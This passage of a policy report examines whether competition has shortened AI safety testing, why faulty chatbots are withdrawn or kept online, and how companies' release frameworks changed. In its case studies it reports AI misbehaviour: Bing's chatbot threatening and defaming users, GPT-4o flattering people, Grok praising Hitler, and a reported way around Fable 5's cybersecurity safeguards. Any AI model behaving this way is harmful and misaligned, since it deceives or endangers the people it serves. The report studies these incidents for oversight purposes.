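OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o wasn't limited to that week. Its red teamers had versions of the model from early March, before the launch on 13 May, and continued until late June. The complaint makes most sense if it concerns the formal tests for dangerous capabilities, which have to use a nearly finished model. Under the rules in OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the company could deploy only models whose risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. GPT-4o met that limit, but OpenAI's staff had less time to check whether it did.

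The evidence of a link to competition is weak. OpenAI launched GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference. A wish to upstage Google would explain the fixed date, but so would ordinary marketing. Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI and resigned that month, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He is a named source on the company's priorities, but that remark doesn't blame a rival.

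### DeepSeek and the Financial Times report

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to match leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would move up some releases in response. He didn't say that OpenAI would test less, and a company can launch a product sooner by delaying other work instead.

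Nolan's article was mainly about Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had led safety work for OpenAI's product launches before leaving the company. Adler wrote that even if one laboratory wants to act responsibly, others can cut corners to catch up, which "pushes all to speed up". This is close to the argument in the race models, but he was describing the industry's incentives, not a particular test that OpenAI had shortened.

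In April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), an Investing.com summary, says the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* compares this with the six months allowed for GPT-4, and says the sources thought OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. A current tester called the practice "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. All three articles repeat the Financial Times report, so they add no independent confirmation to the accounts of its eight unnamed sources.

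The sources said OpenAI had used only older, weaker models when testing whether someone could fine-tune a model (train it further on specialised data) for purposes such as helping to make biological weapons, and so had not fully kept its promise to run these tests. They also complained that it ran some tests on checkpoints instead of the final version. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released and that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

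A few days later OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework. Adler said the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models and accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", according to Fortune (2025), though he was glad overall that the company had updated it. If he read the change correctly, OpenAI removed a written requirement just as people were complaining that the company hadn't fully met it.

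However, the comparison with GPT-4 is misleading. OpenAI's six months covered training, safeguards and tests, while the "days" of 2025 were the time given to particular evaluators. The public was also using a version of GPT-4 for part of those six months, through Bing's new chatbot, as Microsoft confirmed when OpenAI launched the model in March 2023.

GPT-4 was also not typical of its time. AI Lab Watch found that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023 but apparently had no special access to new models for some time after that. Outside testing therefore didn't shrink steadily from months to days.

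### Late and missing system cards

OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card on 8 August 2024, 87 days after launching the model. It released its Deep Research tool in early 2025 and published that tool's system card weeks later. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google still hadn't published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already in use. A Google spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

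The publication dates are public, so anyone can confirm the delays without relying on an unnamed source. A late card means that users had to take the developer's testing on trust, but it doesn't show that the developer tested less. Three cases that journalists noticed also don't show how common delays were.

Ratings of safety frameworks don't fill that gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25 percent for proof that its safeguards were sufficient to meet its thresholds, because the developer described a process for proving this only for models it didn't intend to release externally. That is a low bar on paper, but someone would have to score the developer's older rules in the same way to know whether the bar had fallen.

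### How long outside testers have had

The best available measurements are the testing times that developers and testers have disclosed. The blogger miclchen collected them in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* with the help of an AI model and checked only some of the results. The table gives the figures for models launched from September 2024 on.

| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Time disclosed |
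|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | a week or less |
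| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Testing times have not fallen steadily. METR had about three times as long with GPT-5 as it had with GPT-4.5 six months earlier, even though OpenAI still faced competition. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days to three working days within three months. Many developers disclosed nothing, so the table may not be typical, and different testers look for different things.

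All these periods are shorter than the minimum of 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes as appropriate for most evaluations. METR received GPT-5 20 business days before its launch, but spent about 15 of them on the evaluation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They can use existing benchmarks and prompts, but usually lack time to design a new test, adapt an old one, or repeat one that failed.

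A testing period can become inadequate without getting shorter if the new model is harder to test than the last one. Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and gave no formal assessment, because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time.

In July 2026, some unnamed testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they now had far less time to test models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. The recent figures for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are consistent with this. Testers also often had to share a single connection to the model, which had a usage cap, so they couldn't run large evaluations in the time they had.

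Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios he thought testing periods were short and access was limited because developers let testers in voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". This explanation doesn't depend on competition. Competition may still be why a developer wants to hurry, but outside testers can't refuse a rushed schedule when their access is voluntary.

### Other reasons for shorter tests

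Fewer days of testing don't necessarily mean fewer tests, because a program can run in an afternoon what once took people weeks. Automation explains much of the time saved on repeated question sets, but much less of any time saved on work that depends on people, such as inventing a test for a new ability. A developer could settle this by putting one model through both the old and new procedures and publishing what each missed.

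Developers also release more models than they used to, with smaller changes between them. If a company once tested one model for six months and now tests six updates for a month each, it does as much testing in total as before. If it tests each update for only two weeks, it does less than half as much.

In the *Scope of testing* section of the o1 system card, OpenAI explained that the released versions differed from a nearly final checkpoint mainly in how well they followed instructions and formats. It decided that its earlier results for dangerous capabilities still applied. Reusing results seems sensible for a small change, provided somebody checks that the change was small. In the GPT-4o update of April 2025, several minor changes added up to a major one.

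Longer testing has a drawback besides delay. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change considerably during 20 business days, so the testers' findings may describe a version that nobody will use. A developer can avoid this by giving testers the finished model, but then it has to hold up the launch while they work.

Testing has also become more expensive. Axios reported that evaluators were struggling with the price of computing power, and that one would have to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for a single unpublished software flaw to build a harder test. These costs would exist even if only one company were developing AI.

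### How strong the causal evidence is

| Case | Main kind of evidence | Did the bar fall? | Was a rival the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard, 2023 | Documents, a recording, unnamed staff | Yes, compared with Google's earlier refusals | Very probably |
| Microsoft's Bing, 2023 | Documents, an executive's email, unnamed staff | Unclear | Partly, but not because of ChatGPT |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Unnamed staff, a named witness on priorities | Less time for some tests, same written limit | Possibly |
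| OpenAI's models, early 2025 | Eight unnamed people, Altman's public statement | Probably, but by less than the GPT-4 comparison suggests | Plausibly |
| Late system cards, 2024–2025 | Published documents and their dates | For publication, yes; for testing, unknown | No direct evidence |
| Outside testing, 2024–2026 | Measurement, unnamed testers, a named witness on access | Mixed | Not established |

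Google is the only case with a good comparison, because the company had refused to release similar systems, changed its mind within months of a rival's success, and recorded its reasons along the way. For OpenAI in 2025, there is a public statement about a rival and there are reports of shorter tests, but nobody has shown that the first led to the second. The eight sources, some of whom were in a position to know, believed it did.

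The measurements are compatible with the weaker claim that competition keeps testing short while models become harder to test, but they don't support the claim that it keeps pushing testing times down across the industry. If a close race makes developers careless, as in the race model, they should test for longer when they are well ahead and for less time when a rival has nearly caught up. Ten disclosed testing periods, from two developers and three testers, are far too few to find such a pattern. To look for it, researchers would need to know when testing began and ended for each launch, when the company set the launch date, and which objections its managers overruled.

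## Why faulty products are withdrawn or kept online

Developers can withdraw a product they launched too early, but they seldom remove a whole product once people are using it. They usually switch off one feature, limit how people may use the product, or restore an earlier version. They may not do more because they fear falling behind a rival, but they may also want to avoid losing revenue or provoking protests from users, or the owner may not see a problem.

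The table compares ten well-known cases. The time taken runs from the first wide public reports to the company's first restriction, so it leaves out any period when the company knew about the fault before the public did.

| Case | Fault | When it became public | First action | Time taken | What stayed online | Who forced the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (Microsoft) | Racist and sexist tweets | 23–24 March 2016 | Microsoft took it offline | Within a day | Nothing | Public outcry |
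| Galactica (Meta) | False and offensive scientific text | 15–17 November 2022 | Meta closed the demo | 2 days | The model itself | Public criticism |
| Bing chatbot (Microsoft) | Insults, threats, declarations of love | Mid-February 2023 | Limit on conversation length | A few days | The chatbot | Testers and the press |
| Gemini images (Google) | Historically false images of people | About 21 February 2024 | Google switched off images of people | About a day | Chat and other images | Public outcry |
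| AI Overviews (Google) | False and sometimes dangerous answers | Late May 2024 | Corrections | Days | The feature | Public ridicule |
| GPT-4o update (OpenAI) | Flattery | 25 April 2025 | New instructions, then a rollback | 2 days | An earlier version | Users |
| Grok's posts (xAI) | Antisemitism and praise of Hitler | 8 July 2025 | xAI stopped text replies on X | Same day | The separate Grok app | Public outcry |
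| Grok's images (xAI) | Sexualised images of real people | About 2 January 2026 | Limit to paying users on X | A week | The tool for paying users, and the Grok app | Governments and regulators |
| Character.AI | Chats that families blamed for harm to teenagers | October 2024 | Added warnings, later a ban on open-ended chat for minors | 13 months to the ban | Adult chat, other features for minors | Lawsuits, regulators, the press |
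| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | A way around its cybersecurity safeguards | 12 June 2026 | Anthropic suspended all access | Same day | Anthropic's other models | US Commerce Department |

The cases in the table became famous because their faults were vivid and easy to capture in a screenshot. Cases where a company quietly withdrew a feature before anyone complained, or where nobody traced a harm to a product, never made the news. The table therefore can't show how often companies withdraw faulty products, or whether they do so more often than before. Comparing decisions by the same company is more informative.

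### Tay, Galactica and ChatGPT

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter in March 2016 as an experimental chatbot that would learn from the people it talked to. Fortune (2016) reported that within 24 hours, pranksters, many from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, had started offensive conversations with it. Tay began to post offensive messages itself, and Microsoft shut it down and apologised. Microsoft lost little by doing so, because nobody's work depended on Tay and a version that didn't learn from strangers would have defeated the purpose of the experiment.

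Meta's Galactica was a language model trained on scientific papers and other reference material. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) describes users getting it to claim that land squids exist. Its filter blocked an article about naked mole rats but allowed instructions for a fertiliser bomb. Meta closed the public demo on 17 November 2022. Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, told VentureBeat (2023) that the company closed it so that people "were not misled into using it."

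Ross Taylor, one of Galactica's makers, said the eight-person team was overstretched and released the demo "without checks" (quoted in Willison, 2023). The team also wanted to learn what scientific questions people would ask, so Galactica was partly an attempt to learn from deployment. The model remained available after the demo closed, and The Conversation noted that anyone could still use the code.

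Two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also made up plausible falsehoods, and it stayed online. The industry's standards are unlikely to have changed in that time. OpenAI had acknowledged the weakness when it announced ChatGPT, but according to Taylor, Galactica's demo had also carried four warnings about it. Pineau blamed expectations, saying that people had treated Galactica, a research project, as a finished tool for writing papers. OpenAI made no special claim about ChatGPT's scientific knowledge. Millions of people also liked ChatGPT, and public demand makes it much easier for a company to keep a faulty product online.

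### Bing's chatbot and the limit on conversations

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to people on a waiting list on 7 February 2023. Within about a week, testers were publishing hostile conversations. In *Is Bing too belligerent?* (O'Brien), an Associated Press reporter described how the chatbot compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin and claimed to have evidence linking him to a murder in the 1990s. It told Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* that he didn't really love his wife. When Roose changed the subject to buying a rake, it gave sensible advice and then went back to declaring its love for him.

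In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the chatbot's first week, Microsoft blamed the failures on conversations of 15 or more questions. It thought that long conversations confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied a user's tone. But O'Brien got defensive answers after only a handful of questions. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told him it was "disingenuous" to treat the failures as a matter of tone, since the chatbot sometimes defamed people and could suggest that users harm others.

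On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, with each turn consisting of one question and its answer. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) confirms the date. After five turns the user had to start a new conversation, and the model lost the earlier one. Microsoft's data suggested that the limits would make little difference to most people, since the vast majority found their answers within five turns and only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

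Many testers still wanted longer conversations, and Microsoft began to relax the limits within days. Its follow-up post, *The new Bing and Edge*, announced an increase to six turns per conversation and 60 per day. The limits rose to 10 and 120 in March, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session*, and were 20 and 200 by the end of that month, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023). Microsoft ended the waiting list on 4 May (Microsoft, 2023).

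The final figure for March is higher than the 15 questions at which Microsoft first found the problem. Other changes may have made long conversations safer by then. For example, the chatbot had begun to decline many questions and end the exchange, and Microsoft had planned a setting that let users choose its tone. But the company didn't publish the rate of hostile answers before and after the changes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fault it had fixed and how much it had decided to accept.

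Microsoft also wrote that internal testing wouldn't typically find such long and intricate sessions, which was why it tested in the open. That is a weak defence, because an employee can talk to a chatbot for two hours. Microsoft's real mistake seems to have been misjudging how people would use the chatbot. Yusuf Mehdi, the executive who had defended the launch, told NPR that the company hadn't expected people to hold hours-long conversations on personal subjects (republished by WHYY as *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'*, 2023). He also put the bad cases at "a handful" among a million testers, but those were only the conversations people had chosen to publish. Microsoft could have made a proper count from its logs.

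Competition may well have made Microsoft reluctant to take Bing's chatbot down, since Google was preparing Bard and Microsoft would have lost its head start. But no public document shows that Microsoft kept the chatbot online for that reason. The limit on conversations is enough to explain the decision, because it removed much of the problem while leaving nearly all of the product available.

### Two decisions by Google

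In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini app produced historically inaccurate pictures, including Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense, and the model had become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. Google switched off the generation of images of people three weeks after launching the feature, but kept Gemini's other functions running.

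Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised better launch processes and more red teaming in a note to staff that NPR reviewed (Michigan Public, 2024). About six months later, Google began restoring Gemini's ability to generate images of people, first for paying customers (Google, *New in Gemini*). CBS News' *Google relaunches Gemini AI tool that lets users create images of people* confirmed the return.

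Three months after pausing those images, Google kept AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, online despite their errors and corrected what it could. One summary had suggested using glue to keep cheese on pizza. In *AI Overviews*, its account of the errors, Google traced some to jokes on discussion forums and others to satire, which the system had relied on for subjects with little reliable material on the web.

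The company reported a breach of its content policy on fewer than one in seven million unique queries, according to Search Engine Roundtable. An answer can be false without breaching that policy, so the figure may not include every false answer. At the same rate, a billion summaries a day would include up to about 140 breaches.

Google had strong competitors in both February and May, so competition can't explain the difference by itself. Gemini's fault came from the way Google had tuned it, and it recurred whenever someone asked for certain historical scenes. Google could turn off images of people without changing anything else. The errors in AI Overviews were scattered over many subjects, which made it easier to correct them a few at a time. AI Overviews was also part of Google's main business, whereas Gemini's image tool was three weeks old, so few people can have depended on it.

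### Grok's posts and images

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has its own app and also replies to people publicly on his social network, X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and stopped Grok's text replies on X the same day. Four days later the company apologised and blamed a change to the instructions given to the model. The change was active for 16 hours and, among other things, instructed Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and made it echo users' extremist posts. xAI removed the instructions and restored the replies. The app stayed available while the replies were stopped, and xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, the day after the posts.

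xAI could fix that fault in hours because it had a single recent cause. The second Grok case lasted much longer. In late December 2025, X gave users a button for editing pictures with Grok, including pictures that other people had posted. Users asked it to put women in bikinis or transparent clothing, and Grok published the results as replies. Some of the pictures showed children.

By 2 January, when Reuters reported on the practice, French ministers had referred the images to prosecutors and India's government had given X 72 hours to respond. Musk reacted with laughing emojis to some edited pictures, including one of himself in a bikini. He then warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, which put the responsibility on users and left the tool unchanged. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X urgently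 on 5 January, and on 8 January the European Commission ordered the company to keep its internal documents about Grok.

X imposed its first restriction on 9 January, when it allowed only paying subscribers, whom it could identify more easily, to request images in replies to Grok. Free users could still make such images in the Grok app. The British government complained that X had turned making unlawful images into a premium service.

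Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following two days, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January. The same day, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying users. It said it would also block users from generating such images in countries where they were illegal. The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January. By 1 February, Malaysia and Indonesia had lifted their blocks after receiving assurances from the company.

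Even the second restriction was incomplete. Reuters reporters later tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, telling it that the people shown didn't consent. In the first round of tests, Grok still produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts.

The delay mattered because Grok was making so many sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, used a sample of 20,000 images to estimate that Grok made about three million in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted pictures of people in revealing clothing as well as nudity, and it didn't establish who had consented. If the estimate is roughly right, each day of delay meant about 270,000 more images on average.

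Musk's dislike of restrictions and the attention the feature brought to X explain this delay better than competition does, since the leading rival chatbots generally refused to undress real people. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Musk had long promoted Grok as less censored than its rivals, and he accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship. His views didn't prevent every withdrawal, though, since xAI acted on the antisemitic posts within a day.

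### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5, because it wanted to replace a confusing menu of models with one system that chose how to answer. Software companies routinely retire old versions, and OpenAI was not recalling GPT-4o as a faulty product.

Many users reacted as if they had lost a friend. They preferred GPT-4o's warmth, and some had built their work or daily routines around it. Within a day, Sam Altman announced that subscribers could have it back, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers but not for free users. Altman wrote that suddenly removing models people depended on had been "a mistake" and promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

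By October, OpenAI had evidence from its clinicians that GPT-4o handled difficult conversations about mental health worse than the newest model did. It had already begun transferring some sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to a different model. This reduced the risk without removing the product, but annoyed users who noticed. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that newer models had adopted what people liked about GPT-4o and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. That would be about 800,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025.

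OpenAI therefore restored the model when many people wanted it and retired it when few did. The known difference in safety seems to have influenced the timing less than demand did, though OpenAI also faced lawsuits over GPT-4o by the time it retired the model and may have had reasons it didn't publish. Rivals may have mattered in August, because angry subscribers could switch to another chatbot, but some would have cancelled even if there had been no other chatbot to use.

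When a chatbot's main danger is that people become too attached to it, the fault is unusually hard to correct, because the most attached users will protest most when the company removes it. Some of them may be the people it harms. Their distress also matters, and a person in a fragile state may cope badly with an abrupt loss. A developer could reduce that distress by giving notice, limiting daily use first, and helping people move to a safer model. OpenAI gave no notice in August and 15 days' notice in January.

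### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with strong cybersecurity safeguards. Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted partners. Both went offline three days later because the US government had imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models, including those inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter imposing the controls.

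The order didn't cover American users. But according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that they could do the same.

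Anthropic complied but disputed the standard. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow way around a safeguard shouldn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that position, and the claim about weaker models also comes from Anthropic. However, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

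The controls ended on 30 June, after 18 days, and access returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had confirmed the change. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* attributed the end of the controls to security commitments from Anthropic. The company had also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but interrupted harmless programming work more often.

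The government therefore set the threshold for withdrawing Fable 5, and that threshold was much lower than Anthropic's. The suspension shows how fast a company can take a leading model offline when the law requires it, but it isn't evidence that developers have become more willing to do so voluntarily.

### Whether the withdrawal threshold has risen

Microsoft took Tay offline and Meta closed Galactica's public demo within days, while most later products stayed online in some form. Tay and Galactica were experiments with no paying customers, so this difference is weak evidence that companies now tolerate more known harm before they take a product down.

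A company can also stop withdrawing products without changing its threshold. Suppose a product does 100 units of good a day and its fault does 120 units of harm. A company that weighs them equally will remove it. If engineers find a restriction that prevents 90 percent of the harm and loses 5 percent of the good, the product will do 95 units of good and 12 of harm, and the same company will keep it. Microsoft had such a restriction for Bing, but no comparable way to save an experiment meant to learn from strangers.

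Growth makes the threshold harder to judge. A company that tolerates one serious failure per million conversations accepts one a day from a product with a million daily conversations, and 1,000 a day from a product with a billion. Its standard looks unchanged when measured as a rate, but a thousand times as many people are harmed. The benefits have grown too, so accepting the same rate isn't necessarily wrong. But the larger product also earns more and has more people depending on it, and both give the company reasons unrelated to safety to keep it online.

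The best evidence that one company's threshold for withdrawing products rose comes from Microsoft, which removed Tay within a day in 2016 but kept Bing's chatbot online in 2023, even though some of the chatbot's messages were threats to named people. But Microsoft may have kept Bing's chatbot because it was a useful search tool, its fault appeared in a minority of conversations, and Microsoft could restrict it. Google's record shows no clear trend, since it paused one product and kept another within three months. xAI's slow response to the images shows a high threshold, but the company didn't exist before 2023, so it has no record from before then for comparison.

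Competition is probably not the main reason that faulty products stay online. It should make companies most reluctant to remove a feature when rivals offer a good substitute, yet Google kept its generation of images of people switched off for six months while other companies' image tools remained available. Competition probably mattered more for Bing and for the return of GPT-4o, because the companies risked losing new or existing customers.

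### What courts and regulators can compel

Lawsuits mostly work after somebody has been hurt. A court can award damages or order a company to change or stop a practice, but a case may take years. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors by 25 November, citing news reports and questions from regulators. No court had ordered the change, though the prospect of more lawsuits and new laws gave the company good reason to make it. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and other families.

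Regulators can act sooner if a law covers the product. The US Federal Trade Commission can obtain orders that take a technology out of use, as it did in 2023, when the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. California's attorney general sent xAI a letter on 16 January 2026 demanding that it stop producing the sexualised images, but he would have had to go to court to enforce the demand. Since May 2026, the federal Take It Down Act has given platforms 48 hours from a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent. This duty covers only the images, so the tool that made them can stay online. Export controls are much more powerful. The Commerce Department used them to cut off Fable 5 on the evening it sent its letter, without a court hearing first.

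In Britain, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and in serious cases can ask a court to make internet providers block a service. In its Grok investigation, Ofcom could examine X as a social network, but it said in February 2026 that the Online Safety Act didn't let it investigate the making of illegal images in the separate Grok app.

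In the European Union, the Digital Services Act covers large platforms such as X. It allows urgent interim measures and fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The AI Act covers the models themselves. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model. If necessary, it can then ask the provider to comply with the rules, to reduce a serious risk, or to withdraw the model, recall it or restrict its availability. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

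This power applies to the European market, so a company could withdraw a model there and keep selling it elsewhere. Gemini's images and Grok's posts went wrong largely because of the instructions and settings around the models, so a regulator could deal with those faults without removing a model from the market. If a developer has published a model's weights, a recall order can't retrieve the copies people have already downloaded.

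## Company release rules and the models held back in 2026

The US government made Anthropic suspend Fable 5, but usually the developer alone decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The leading developers explain in their safety frameworks how they will decide. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described the basic idea in 2023. A developer sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific safeguards at each one, and prepares to pause if those safeguards aren't ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common feature of companies' policies, though their approaches differ.

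Written rules let outsiders check whether a company has changed its release threshold. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made their rules easier to relax, but in 2026 both held back models they could have sold.

### From a test result to a condition for release

According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. In April 2025 it tracked three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

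OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for each category of risk it tracks. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and a model at the Critical level could open new ones. At High, the framework forbids deployment until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. At Critical, it also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

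Suppose tests show that a model can break into well-defended networks. The developer trains it to refuse such requests and adds a classifier to catch the ones it doesn't refuse. If attackers make 10,000 attempts a month, the model refuses 95 percent, and the classifier stops 90 percent of the rest, 50 attempts still succeed. The developer has to judge whether 50 is few enough, because the framework doesn't specify a limit.

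At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews separate reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards. It then makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the process. The test result therefore triggers a duty, but the people who run the business decide whether the company has met it.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

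OpenAI (2025) said its framework was based partly on iterative deployment, so it expected to revise the rules as it learned. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, the original December 2023 text limited development and deployment based on a model's level of risk. OpenAI could then deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 revision replaced this ceiling with a requirement to sufficiently minimise risk.

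Under the old rule, outsiders could compare a published grade with a published limit, which they can't do with the new rule's word "sufficiently". The new rule isn't necessarily weaker, since both versions consider the risk that remains after safeguards. The revision also added a separate report on safeguards, which gives reviewers more to examine.

A new clause deals with competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promised to do four things first:

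- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- establish that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The last condition still allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards considerably. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99 percent of misuse attempts and a rival released a similar model whose safeguards stopped 80 percent, OpenAI could drop to 85 percent and still be more protective than the rival. The share of misuse attempts that succeed on OpenAI's model would then rise from 1 percent to 15 percent.

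The condition about overall risk might prevent that, depending on the baseline. If a company compares each adjustment with the risk at the time, a 5 percent increase may never look meaningful, but ten in a row raise the risk by 63 percent. The promise of public acknowledgement is the most useful of the four to outsiders because it lets them object before a second company cites OpenAI's change as a reason for its own.

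### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Under a footnote in the October 2024 version, similar to OpenAI's later clause, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic's model would then add little risk. If it did so, it would press the US government to regulate.

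Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

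Anthropic's reason was that the world could become less safe if only careful developers paused. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research on the most capable models.

Anthropic's exception is much broader than OpenAI's, which applies only after a rival has released something dangerous. Anthropic can go ahead if a rival is close behind, whatever that rival has released. In a tight race no company has a significant lead, so the conditions for pausing may never arise. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leading team similarly takes more precautions only as its lead grows.

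### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It reasoned that some safeguards benefit society much less unless every developer of equally capable systems applies them.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, has no comparable clause, but it takes other developers into account indirectly. Meta promised not to release a model at its "high" level of risk and to stop developing one at its "critical" level. A model reaches the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so a Meta model would not qualify if a rival's model already enabled the same outcome. Meta defended this focus on added risk partly by citing the benefits of releasing models openly.

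xAI took a more numerical approach in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. Its conditions for deployment included answering fewer than one in 20 restricted requests on dangerous subjects and giving dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. xAI presented these figures as a way to make its risk management measurable. They are easier to check than a promise to minimise risk, but a model that lied in 49 percent of the test's cases would pass.

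### Whether a careless rival is a good excuse

One objection to clauses about rivals is that they let the least careful company set the level of risk for everyone. Developers answer that it does so anyway, because the public is exposed to that company's model whatever the others do.

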